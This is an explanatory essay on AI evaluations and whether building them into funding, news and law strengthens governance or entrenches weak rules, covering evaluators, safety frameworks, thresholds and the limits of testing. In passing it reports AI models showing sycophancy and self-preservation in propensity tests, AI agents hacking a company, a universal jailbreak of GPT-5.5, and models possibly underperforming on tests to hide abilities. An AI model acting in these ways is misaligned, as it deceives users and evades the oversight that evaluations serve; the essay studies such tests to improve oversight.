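# Do built-in AI evaluations strengthen governance or entrench weak rules?

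## What it means to build AI evaluations into funding, news and law

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these tests while they build a model and again before they release it. Since about 2023, governments, funders, journalists and developers have used the results to decide which precautions a company adopts, whether a public agency may use a product, and how fast newspapers say the field is moving. Some observers expect this to make stricter rules easier to introduce, while others expect it to help keep weak rules in place.

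### A small test and its score

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could help someone break into computers. She sets up 40 practice machines, each with a security flaw and a hidden line of text that only an intruder could read. The model gets a command line and one hour on each machine. It recovers 26 of the 40 lines, and she reports a score of 65%. Many cyber evaluations have roughly this form, with a set of tasks, stated conditions, a scoring rule and a final score.

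The score depends on the test conditions. Allowing ten attempts at each machine would probably raise it. A version of the model that refuses hacking requests might score close to zero. Neither result would be a mistake, because each test would measure something different.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers push it to do its best. This pushing, called elicitation, involves better prompts, extra tools and sometimes further training. A tester who elicits badly will report a lower score than a determined user could reach. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do without being pushed, such as whether it flatters users or cheats on a task when cheating is easy. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of propensity evaluations they had run on each other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's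 AI Models* reports that the companies looked for sycophancy, self-preservation and willingness to support misuse, and that Anthropic found models from both companies were sycophantic to some degree.

Safety tests and capability tests call for different settings. In its August update to the GPT-5.6 documentation, OpenAI said it ran safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest reasoning settings because those cover most real use. It ran capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. In a post on outside cyber testing, OpenAI (2026) explained that some testers lower the safeguards so that the score reflects the model's underlying capability rather than the public product's behavior. A reader who sees "65%" in a headline needs to know which kind of test produced it.

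Other evaluations test the safeguards, often by red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), when the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past the safeguards. OpenAI says it has since dealt with the problem.

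Some evaluations measure people as well as models. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) describes a study of whether GPT-4 helps people find information about making biological threats. Half the participants, chosen at random, used the internet and other non-AI sources, and the other half also had GPT-4. The model gave "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive. Much of the dangerous information was already easy to find online, so the result would be hard to interpret without the control group.

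Evaluations have also had to change as AI models have changed. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations tested models as chatbots, by asking them questions as a user would. Current models carry out long tasks on a computer, so a question-and-answer test misses much of what they can do.

### Who does the testing

An evaluator is whoever runs or checks the tests, most often the developer itself. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who heads a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, estimated that there are only a few dozen outside evaluation organisations worldwide.

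The best-known outside evaluators are small specialist groups, mostly nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), in Berkeley, measures how long and difficult a task a model can complete. It increasingly does other work too, and its *Featured Research* list includes reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and an investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. Apollo Research studies whether models might covertly work against their developers. SecureBio tests whether models know biology that could help an attacker. Commercial firms also take part, including the consultancy Accenture through its AI business Faculty.

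Governments have their own evaluators, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Department of Commerce made out of the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. Several evaluators can test the same model. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI named the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and a firm called Pattern Labs as its outside testers. OpenAI also said that assessors of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the release candidates.

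Outside testers have usually worked from a distance, on nearly finished models. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received remote access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, along with the raw reasoning text the model produces before it answers. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explained that someone on the inside could watch training, talk to staff and examine the decisions behind a model's behaviour. Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI has its own programme, though NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged it much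 more restrictive than the access the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Evaluations and audits overlap, and people often use the two words interchangeably. An evaluation produces a finding about a model, while an audit is an outsider's check of whether a developer meets a stated standard or keeps its own stated policy, so it may also cover security, record-keeping and who makes which decision. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as tests of models that confirm or add evidence to safety claims. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for wider audits that cover the whole company and models it uses only internally. They sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest, where they place the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company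 provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

### From a score to a decision

A score of 65% doesn't require anyone to act unless someone has decided in advance what should follow from it. Most large developers have done this in a safety framework, a written policy of their own that links test results to precautions. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other leading companies followed, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, at first tracked four areas of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting autonomously.

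The central part of a framework is the threshold, a level of measured capability or risk at which the policy calls for action. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* gave an example from 2025. If Anthropic finds that a model could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical or biological weapons, the company must add new security protections before releasing it. Laws can also contain thresholds, in which case a regulator or court may help decide whether a model has crossed one.

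Developers report evaluation results in a system card, a document they publish with the model. According to the August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested two models for their ability to speed up AI research, found that neither reached the threshold it labels "High", and on that basis gave them the same safeguards as the existing GPT-5.6. By contrast, in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons.

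### How a test becomes a fixture

An evaluation becomes a fixture once something outside the laboratory depends on it: a budget, a reputation, a legal duty.

Funders can pay for AI evaluations directly. In 2024, Anthropic offered to finance outsiders who would build tests, as Digital Trends reported in *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI*. Governments can include testing in their contracts, and the sums involved grow as they use more AI. US federal agencies reported 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, more than double the previous year's number. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that nearly signed a licence for an AI product whose terms forbade any "test or review" of it. A federal agency could hardly accept that clause, because the White House budget office requires agencies to measure and monitor the AI they use.

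The use of AI evaluations in insurance is still mostly a plan. An insurer who covers harm from AI needs some evidence of how likely the harm is, and a test or audit could supply it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require AI contractors to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. They also recommend including audit requirements in public purchasing, with the strongest for health and defence.

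AI evaluations can gain influence through publicity, without being written into a contract. Leaderboards rank models by score, and companies advertise high rankings. News outlets ran headlines saying that GPT-4 had passed the bar exam, although practising law involves much more than the exam. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that the same evaluations serve as marketing, tools of governance and evidence for or against regulation.

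METR's chart of task lengths is probably the most famous case. It plots models by how long a human would take to do the hardest programming tasks each model can manage. That time was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) credits the chart with much of the recent impression that progress is accelerating, and also notes that METR's uncertainty range for the 12-hour figure ran from 5 to 66 hours.

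Rules vary in how firmly they bind. A company can rewrite its own safety framework. A code sets out practices that several companies accept, sometimes with a regulator's approval. A statute binds everyone it covers until a legislature changes it. Some statutes offer a safe harbour, which is legal protection for a company that has passed a specified check. In the United States, a federal law can also override state laws, which is called pre-emption. A federal "ceiling" bars stricter state rules, while a federal "floor" allows them.

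Abdu and Jacobs warn that policy debates tend to give evaluations the authority of standards. In the usual technical sense, a standard is an agreed way of doing something that experts develop and a recognised body typically approves. But anyone can write an evaluation, including the company selling the model.

The federal purchasing rules show that built-in evaluations can survive a change of president. In March 2024, under President Biden, the budget office told agencies to test AI systems that affect safety or rights before using them. In April 2025, under President Trump, it replaced those two categories with a single "high-impact" one. It kept the testing before use, the written impact assessment, the independent reviewer inside the agency and the monitoring afterwards, as Ho and colleagues detail.

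The main steps since late 2023, in order:

- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and sets up what is now the AI Security Institute.
- May 2024: at a second summit, in Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish safety frameworks.
- August 2024: the European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- November 2024: the US AI Safety Institute launches TRAINS, a taskforce of several agencies for testing national-security risks.
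- May 2025: Anthropic applies its Level 3 protections to a model for the first time.
- June 2025: the US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
- February–March 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI open their internal models to a pilot risk assessment, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).
- 12 September 2026: Altman promises to match Anthropic's pledge of embedded evaluators, a date given by the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
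- 29 September 2026: executives of six companies sign the White House accord, a voluntary pledge that includes working with an outside auditor or evaluator.
- 15 October 2026: Anthropic announces METR's employee-like access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).
- 16 November 2026: OpenAI names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with tasks that ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out one by one.

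### Strengthening, entrenchment and the word "weak"

The fact that a built-in evaluation lasts doesn't show whether it does good. In the earlier example of the 40 practice machines, a government could decide to buy only from developers who have run the test and who add safeguards if a model scores above 50%.

A scheme strengthens governance if it makes a stricter rule easier to write, pass or enforce. Here, for example, a legislature might extend the duty to every large developer two years later and borrow the test method, and the new regulator might hire people who learned the work under the old scheme. Anyone can check for these changes in bills, hiring and enforcement records.

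Entrenchment means that a weak rule becomes harder to replace because money, reputations or laws depend on it. Suppose attackers adopt techniques that the test on the 40 machines doesn't cover. Officials propose a harder test, but vendors have built their sales around the old certificate, insurers have priced policies on it, and both lobby to keep it. The signs of entrenchment would be testimony against the change, failed amendments, and a test that stays in force after its designers have disowned it. A related outcome is displacement, in which a mild scheme reduces demand for a stricter one or makes it less likely to pass. An example would be a legislator who votes against a licensing bill "because we already test", if the existing test actually changed the vote.

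To say that a scheme strengthened governance or entrenched weak rules is to make a claim about what would have happened without it. Bills fail for many reasons, and a stricter law might have passed even without an earlier scheme. One scheme can also do both, when a new law makes a voluntary test compulsory but writes an outdated threshold into its text.

People also disagree about which rules are weak. Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", while critics told CNBC that the arrangement was like asking the biggest banks to protect the public from a financial crisis. People who think the risks are small don't see light rules as a fault, and may welcome one that is hard to replace because it spares companies and customers the cost of a heavier one. "Weak" is most useful as a description when it refers to a specific risk. A rule is weak against that risk if a developer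 can fully comply and still leave the danger largely unchanged.

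## The case that evaluations strengthen governance and the case that they entrench weak rules

Most people who argue about built-in evaluations agree that voluntary testing leaves serious risks uncovered. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) recommended that developers adopt what most people now call safety frameworks, but warned that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks. Many critics of those policies also wanted binding law. Supporters and critics disagree about whether a mild scheme makes a strict one more or less likely.

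### The case for strengthening

The argument that mild schemes prepare the way for strict ones has four premises:

1. Legislators can't sensibly require a test until somebody knows how to run it.
2. Test results give legislators and voters evidence of what AI models can do, and some of them will act on it.
3. Companies will accept some tests voluntarily, and a legislature can later make those tests compulsory.
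4. Regulation of other dangerous products grew in steps, and the early steps made the later ones easier.

Legislators find it hard to pass a rule for a new technology when nobody can say how officials would carry it out, but few people will work out the details of a rule that doesn't exist. Legislators can get around this by creating an agency with broad powers, like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and leaving the details to it. That takes more political will, and the agency may turn into a slow bureaucracy that achieves little. Evaluators offer an alternative because they can work out the details before a rule exists. In the example of the 40 practice machines, the method and the trained staff would already be in place, so a bill could concentrate on who must take the test and what follows from a high score.

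Turning a voluntary test into a legal requirement is harder than this suggests. Developers who cooperate with a voluntary test risk little from a bad score. Once a release depends on the score, they have a reason to dispute the tasks, the time limit and the threshold, and a method that worked well among volunteers may not survive its first legal challenge. Even so, a legislature is better off with a contested test than with none.

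The premise about evidence appears in Apollo Research's published theory of change, its account of how it expects its work to do good. Apollo hopes that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour will persuade governments that the problem is grave, and that some will then propose compulsory safety measures or rules that slow AI progress. *A starter guide for Evals*, by Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, makes a weaker claim. He expects results to improve the decisions of lawmakers, companies and the public, but says that evaluations, like testing in a pandemic, aren't sufficient by themselves.

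Some politicians ask for evidence of this kind. In 2024, several members of Congress from California opposed a state AI safety bill, SB 1047, arguing that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom also called for an approach based on empirical evidence. If they meant it, a good evaluation could have changed their minds. But rules that force companies to disclose what they know are one of the main ways outsiders learn about risks, so a legislature that waits for proof of harm before passing such rules may wait a long time.

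Apollo also lists the assumptions behind its plan, including that regulations require external, independent audits and action after a worrying result. So Apollo expects evaluations both to help bring about strict rules and to do much of their good under them. Critics call this a fatal flaw because they think no such rules exist. Defenders cite the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and AI laws in Texas and South Korea, and they believe that evaluators' work often helped to get these laws passed and taken seriously. These laws show that the critics' claim is too sweeping, but they don't settle the matter, since a law can mention testing without attaching any consequence to the result.

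In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, METR founder Beth Barnes explains why companies might accept tests before any law requires them. She argues that a developer may skip a precaution because it expects a rival to skip it. If all developers agree in advance that a particular test result will lead to a particular precaution, each has less reason to fear that another will gain by being reckless. The agreement only works if the test is concrete, so for each generation of models, her group planned to identify the most plausible route to catastrophe, work out what properties a model would need for it, and design a test for those properties.

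Paul Christiano, a researcher who had helped refine the idea of responsible scaling policies, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (October 2023) that these policies could support legislation. He thought a published policy would let outsiders judge whether a company's plans were adequate and press it to improve them. He also thought officials could use existing practice to inform or justify a rule, and that companies and evaluators would develop the procedures and experience that many kinds of regulation need. Finally, he expected the policies to make it more respectable to say that safe development can require serious precautions, including a pause.

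Christiano acknowledged that much of this was judgement. He said that he wasn't an expert on policy, but that people with more experience of it broadly shared his impression. He also said he would have "significant reservations" about the policies if he thought they made regulation harder. He had mostly seen people propose them where the likely alternative was to do less, and his argument depends heavily on this. Someone who believes that a strict law was within reach will compare the same voluntary policy with that law, and can reject the policy while agreeing with Christiano about everything it contains.

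The defenders' favourite precedent is the history of drug regulation. Congress acted against adulterated and mislabelled drugs in 1906. In 1938 it required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe, and in 1962 it required them to show that the drugs were also effective. Defenders of evaluators hope to go through a similar sequence much faster. They concede that the 1962 change also needed public outrage over a disaster, so it is unclear how much the earlier laws contributed.

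### The case for entrenchment

The opposing case comes from writers who disagree with one another on a good deal, including whether evaluations are worth having. Put together, their premises are these:

1. When a worrying result has no consequence, people learn to ignore the next one.
2. When people see tests taking place, they assume that somebody has the risk under control.
3. Developers design many of the tests and decide who gets access, so reliance on testing moves decisions from public bodies to companies.
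4. Evaluators look for proof of danger, and a developer can go ahead whenever they fail to find it.
5. Evaluations use up money, talent and political attention that could have gone into stricter law.

The premise about ignored results comes from *The AI Eval Political Economy*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht. When he wrote it, no jurisdiction made a model's release depend on a specific test result, and developers' own promises were often vague. Developers published worrying results and released the models anyway, while evaluators rarely said whether a release was a good idea. Leicht thinks this damages evaluators however one reads the results. If the results show serious danger now, evaluators should be demanding a halt. If they only show where the technology is heading, which is Leicht's own view, the alarm around them is exaggerated, and people will discount a later result that deserves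 alarm.

Leicht illustrates the danger with OpenAI's o1 model. Suppose o1 does no substantial damage, and a legislature later considers a law that would block a model's release if it had bad test results. Opponents could point out that evaluators had worried about o1 too, that OpenAI released it anyway, and that nothing happened.

That would be poor reasoning. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Simeon Campos, who has worked on AI standards and writes as simeon_c (2023), quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Engineers had seen damage to the rocket seals on earlier flights. Feynman regarded the damage as a warning that nobody fully understood the equipment, and he did not think the safe return of those flights guaranteed that the next would be safe. But legislators can find poor reasoning persuasive, which is all Leicht's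 argument requires. He explains how this could happen and predicts that it will, but gives no example of it having happened. Voters who watch companies release models after bad results might instead become angry enough to demand a law.

Leicht describes three further risks, which make it easier to dismiss results:

- *Conflicts of interest.* The same funders often support evaluators and the policy groups that lobby for evaluations. Dan Hendrycks took part in drafting SB 1047 while he was involved in Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. He resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks it cost the bill support.
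- *Drama.* The press and social media reward frightening findings, and a headline is almost as good if the model misbehaves in 1% of trials as in 50%. Developers gain as well, because a dangerous ability suggests a powerful product.
- *Ambiguity.* If a model schemes after a tester has prompted it to, worried readers see a dangerous model and unworried ones see a tester who got what she asked for. They will struggle to agree on a threshold.

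Leicht still calls evaluations a cornerstone of safety policy. He wants each set of results to lead to a recommendation, anywhere from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", and a statement of whether the concern is about this model or future ones. The recommendation needn't come from the evaluator. He worries about expanding tests before anyone has settled what should follow from them, and says more uptake under those conditions might make things worse.

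Campos develops the premise about false reassurance by comparing responsible scaling policies with risk management in other dangerous industries. In those industries, a company first decides how likely and how severe an accident it will tolerate. It then lists the ways an accident could happen, estimates the probability of each, and changes the design until the total is acceptable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, requires reactor designs to keep the theoretical frequency of core damage to once every 10,000 years. The AI policies had no such number. They named capabilities that would call for more precautions, without showing that a model would be acceptably safe if it lacked those capabilities, or if it had them and the precautions were in place. In Campos's scheme, evaluations are most useful for monitoring risks that a company has already identified and estimated, and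 they can't replace the estimate.

He feared that the name "responsible scaling" would mislead policymakers. If a policy permits a 1% chance of catastrophe, he wrote, "catastrophic scaling" would describe it better. He suggested calling the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and opening each with a statement that the commitments can't be shown to be sufficient and shouldn't become public policy. Each would also point to a second document with rules that would be sufficient.

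Christiano agreed with much of this. He thought a very good policy might cut risk tenfold. One reader on the Alignment Forum copy of his post called that estimate "wild", arguing that much depends on how difficult the underlying problem turns out to be. But Christiano wrote that a tenfold cut would still leave a lot of risk, that people could reasonably object to calling a 1% chance of extinction "responsible", and that the name might have to be dropped. He wanted critics to use the policies' failings to argue for stronger legal requirements.

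Christiano and Campos still disagreed about how policies develop. Christiano expected a rough policy to improve through repeated revision. Campos replied, in effect, that nobody had shown a framework of this kind improving substantially within a few years, which was the time available. Other supporters of the policies objected to Campos's tactics, arguing that if a conditional pause is better than the status quo, it seems perverse to fight it because people might mistake it for enough. That objection is persuasive only if the mistake is rare or harmless, and it isn't harmless if it leads legislators to vote against a stronger bill.

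A critic who replied to Christiano's post described how the downside might arise. A company invents its own way of managing risk, ignoring more comprehensive methods that already exist, and builds in the assumption that it can keep making larger models. It then lobbies governments to make that method law. The resulting statute would be binding and might look like the progress Christiano hoped for, but it would protect the company's plans from stricter rules. The critic called this regulatory capture, the usual term for an industry shaping its own regulation.

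Abdu and Jacobs argue more generally that where AI evaluations lack an agreed standard, the ability to write a test begins to pass for expertise in its subject, and so for authority over it. OpenAI, for example, has presented its technical work as leadership on child safety, bias and elections, on which specialists in consumer protection or civil rights might expect to have more say. In other fields, experts and affected groups agree on a standard before an evaluation checks whether a product meets it. The International Organization for Standardization, for instance, has voting procedures, rules for balanced representation and ways of dealing with objections. With AI, the evaluation often comes first, and companies can pick from many competing tests.

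As an example of how this can delay regulation, Abdu and Jacobs cite Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy compared with the testing of cars and aeroplanes, and that funding for measurement was important to make a testing regime effective. They read this as a case for more research first and regulation later. A defender of evaluations could take him to mean only that a law needs a working test. Deciding between these readings would require checking whether Anthropic supported or opposed binding rules as the tests improved.

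Abdu and Jacobs want governments to keep using evaluations. "Governance by evaluation is not the problem", they write. They want public bodies to agree on standards before anyone designs the tests, with procedures that represent the public interest. They also admit that industry has often dominated ordinary standard-setting, so their remedy would need protection against capture too.

### The campaigners' objection

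Most of these critics want to repair evaluation schemes, but a smaller group would rather stop funding them. Gabriel Alfour's *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) gives the background to this position. He argues that most politicians and members of the public have never heard of the risk of extinction from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In his view, policy organisations act as if these people knew of the risk and needed persuading, and so worry too much about seeming respectable. Alfour advises ControlAI, an AI policy nonprofit, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking.

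Some campaigners think that evaluators have drawn effort away from a ban on superintelligence. An evaluator can work for years on dangerous capabilities without mentioning extinction, which makes the job comfortable for staff and funders who would rather not campaign. These campaigners also think that even an accurate result can do harm, because a politician who hears that a model can't yet help build a weapon may conclude that the whole subject can wait.

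Defenders of evaluations doubt that work on evaluations and work on legislation compete for people and money. They say that tests and laws depend on each other, and that someone who is good at designing cyber evaluations might not be much use as a lobbyist. Neither side has good figures on where the people and money would otherwise have gone. Whether the two compete probably depends on the funder. A foundation with a fixed budget for AI safety has to choose between them, whereas a government laboratory's budget might have gone to something unrelated.

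The campaigners also deny that evaluators are independent. Developers decide who may test a model, when, and under what confidentiality terms. METR's chief executive has said she wouldn't describe its early work as meaningful oversight, partly because confidentiality agreements left METR without formal permission to raise an alarm. Staff also move between evaluators and developers, and many of them know one another socially.

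Defenders reply that personal ties like these exist wherever expertise is scarce, including between Wall Street and its regulators, and that critics should judge evaluators by their decisions. They worry more about access, since an evaluator who expects to lose it after a critical report has a direct reason to soften the report. Another participant in the debate considers the personal ties strong evidence that evaluators aren't truly independent, and would like to see a competent evaluation firm from outside the same social circle.

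Leicht's complaint about conflicts of interest is that evaluators look too close to the AI safety movement, whereas the campaigners think they are too close to the companies. Both complaints can be true of the same organisation. An evaluator that took less money from the safety movement would address Leicht's complaint but might become more dependent on fees from developers.

### Who has to prove what

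The argument about the burden of proof is the most quoted objection to evaluations, and it conflates several things. *Shifting the burden of proof* opposes the practice of treating a model as safe when an evaluation team has searched for evidence that it is dangerous and found none. The campaigners add that when experts disagree about whether a technology could kill everyone, its developers should have to prove that it won't.

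The objection is technically sound, since a low score may only reflect weak elicitation or too little testing time. Britain's AI Security Institute accepts the general point and says its evaluations aren't comprehensive and aren't meant to label any system "safe".

The burden of proof was on the public before AI evaluators existed, so it doesn't come from testing. In most legal systems, and certainly in the common-law countries where many AI companies are based, a company may sell a new product unless a law forbids it or sets conditions, and people who want such a law have to persuade a legislature to pass it. The California politicians who asked for evidence of mass casualties were applying this default. If every evaluator closed tomorrow, developers would not have to prove anything more than they do today. Evaluations may even lighten the public's burden, since they are one of the few ways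 to produce the evidence such politicians ask for.

The burden of proof within an existing law is a separate matter, and it can depend heavily on how the scheme is designed. Suppose three statutes all use the test on the 40 machines. Under the first, a regulator may block a model only after showing that it scores above 50%. Under the second, the developer must show, with this test and any other evidence it has, that the model won't give serious help to intruders. The third gives a safe harbour to any developer whose model scores below 50%, so a company hit by an AI-assisted attack can no longer sue, whatever the company can prove.

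Several people on both sides favour something like the second statute. Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. One assumption concerns future models, whose abilities testers have to infer from current ones. A developer that can't defend this inference gains little from a good score on today's model. Christiano, too, expected that Anthropic would need an affirmative case for safety before operating at the fourth level of its policy, and thought that making one would require new science.

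Campos points out that the less anyone understands a system, the harder it is to show that it is safe, and that nobody understands large AI models as well as engineers understand reactors. A law that required developers to prove safety to a nuclear standard might therefore stop the development of advanced AI for years, and that prospect divides people more sharply than the legal argument does. The campaigners want development to stop. Christiano thought that a worldwide, enforced pause would reduce risk further than the policies he supported, but that it would be costly and politically difficult, and he didn't want it to be the only option. Officials who reject a pause need some intermediate standard of proof, and evaluations are likely to supply part of it.

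So the burden-of-proof argument does not correctly describe how evaluators have affected the law, but it is a good reason to check in a scheme's text who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

### How both cases can be right

Most of the premises behind the two cases are true of some evaluation schemes and false of others. For example, a government could pay its own institute to run the cyber test, publish every score, require added safeguards for scores above 50%, and let a regulator change the tasks and the threshold each year. Officials would gain experience, a bad score would have a publicly visible effect, and the regulator could make the test harder without a new statute. Most of the reasons to expect entrenchment would not apply to this scheme.

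Suppose another government accepts a certificate from any firm the developer hires. Its statute names the 2026 version of the test, gives certified companies a safe harbour, and bars local governments from requiring more. The staff may be just as skilled and the test just as good, but once the test is out of date, the certified companies will have a reason to defend it. Christiano's condition for changing his mind would probably apply in this case.

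Real schemes usually mix features of the two. Their effect can also depend on who is in power. A government that wants strict rules can use an evaluator's findings to support them, while a government that opposes strict rules can cite the evaluator's existence as evidence that they are unnecessary.

The premises of the two cases lead to seven questions to ask about any scheme. The table gives the answers each side would expect.

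| Question | What supporters of evaluations expect | What critics expect |
|---|---|---|
| Can the evaluation support the decision that rests on it? | Well enough for a first rule, and better with practice | Often not: a clean result shows little, yet officials treat it as evidence of safety |
| Who pays the evaluator, grants access and controls publication? | Developers at first, with more public money and legal rights of access later | Developers keep control, and evaluators who need access hold back criticism |
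| How are results read in the news and by the public? | People learn what models can do and ask for action | People feel reassured by the tests, or grow used to alarming results |
| Does a bad result change what the developer does? | Sometimes, and more often as thresholds become specific | Rarely: the release goes ahead, and the next warning counts for less |
| Does the legal text let the rule be tightened later? | Yes: officials can update tests and thresholds as they learn | No: the text fixes an early test or bars stricter rules, and companies defend it |
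| Does a mild scheme take the place of a stricter one? | No: it is a first step, as early drug law was | Yes: legislators think they have dealt with the problem |
| Have AI evaluations so far led to stricter law or stood in for it? | New laws have drawn on evaluators' methods, staff and findings | Testing has mostly stood in for law, or shaped laws that suit the companies |

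## Can the evaluation support the decision that rests on it?

A high score is more informative about a model's abilities than a low one. In the example of the 40 practice machines, the model recovered 26 hidden lines, so it can break into at least that many machines of that kind. It failed on the other 14, but perhaps only because the tester gave it poor tools or an hour was too short. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that an evaluation can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have brought out everything the model can do.

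In CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common flaw that lets a program write data past the end of the memory reserved for it. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. The model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. An official who had relied on the 5% figure would have badly underestimated the danger.

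The lower bound has limits too. A program that had memorised the 40 hidden lines would get a perfect score even if it couldn't hack anything. Anthropic found a much milder problem in Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. A few of the model's correct answers came from unintended solutions, so Anthropic cut its best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

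A genuine success on an evaluation may also fail to carry over to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the blogger rameznaam uses data on how OpenAI and Google staff work with AI to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate the length of research tasks AI can handle. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluations can also underestimate what AI can do, since people outside the laboratory may find approaches the testers never tried.

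### The assumptions behind a reassuring result

Barnett and Thiergart's earlier paper, *Declare and Justify*, sets out what must be true for a low score to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Evaluators usually list the ways a model could cause harm, design tasks to stand in for those harms, try to get the model to do the tasks, and call for some action if it succeeds. Each of the first three steps depends on an assumption.

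The evaluators' threat model must include every important route to harm. This may be achievable for misuse by people if the evaluators know the subject as well as the attackers do, though a hostile state's expertise would be hard to match. A model acting on its own might find a route that no human has considered.

*Proxy tasks.* The evaluation can support the decision only if a model that fails the practice task is also unable to do the real thing. All the flaws on the 40 machines are in software, so a model that recovered none of the hidden lines might still write an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password, which would let an intruder in.

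*Elicitation.* To assess the risk of misuse, testers only have to get more out of the model than attackers could. They can gain an advantage by using a version without safety training or by training the model further on the dangerous task. To assess the risk from a model acting on its own, they would have to bring out almost everything it can do, including abilities it might hide by deliberately performing badly on tests.

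The paper lists seven more assumptions for anyone who wants to use current results to predict future models. The shakiest is developers' expectation that milder "precursor" abilities will appear early enough for a test to catch them before the dangerous ones emerge. Nobody can currently show that the precursors must come first, or that the gap will be longer than the time between tests.

Under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, outside experts would review the justifications that developers publish. Development should halt if the tests reveal unacceptable danger or if the justifications are missing or inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions should hold "with very high probability". Barnett and Thiergart say that many of the assumptions can't be justified at present, and that they don't know how anyone could justify the elicitation assumption for autonomous systems. A regulator who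 enforced the proposal strictly would therefore have to stop work on the most advanced models now.

A regulator could accept the diagnosis without adopting that remedy. It could require the same declaration but, if the justification is weak, refuse to count the test as evidence of safety and demand more safeguards. This would give developers less reason to improve the underlying science than a halt would, but far more governments would probably consider it.

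A voluntary practice similar to the declaration already exists. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. So a developer can make such a declaration and an outsider can use it. It is much less clear whether a regulator could reject a bad one and defend that decision in court.

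### No failures in 100 trials

Suppose testers ask a model in 100 different ways to help them break into a computer, and it refuses every time. The measured failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 100 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)^100. When *p* is 1%, that chance is about 37%, so 100 refusals would not be surprising. When *p* is 3%, it falls to about 5%, the usual cut-off for calling a result surprising.

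Statisticians use the "rule of three" for this. After *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 100 trials the limit is 3%, or up to 30,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. Testers would need about three million trials without a failure to bring the limit down to one in a million.

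Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 3% chance of working, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

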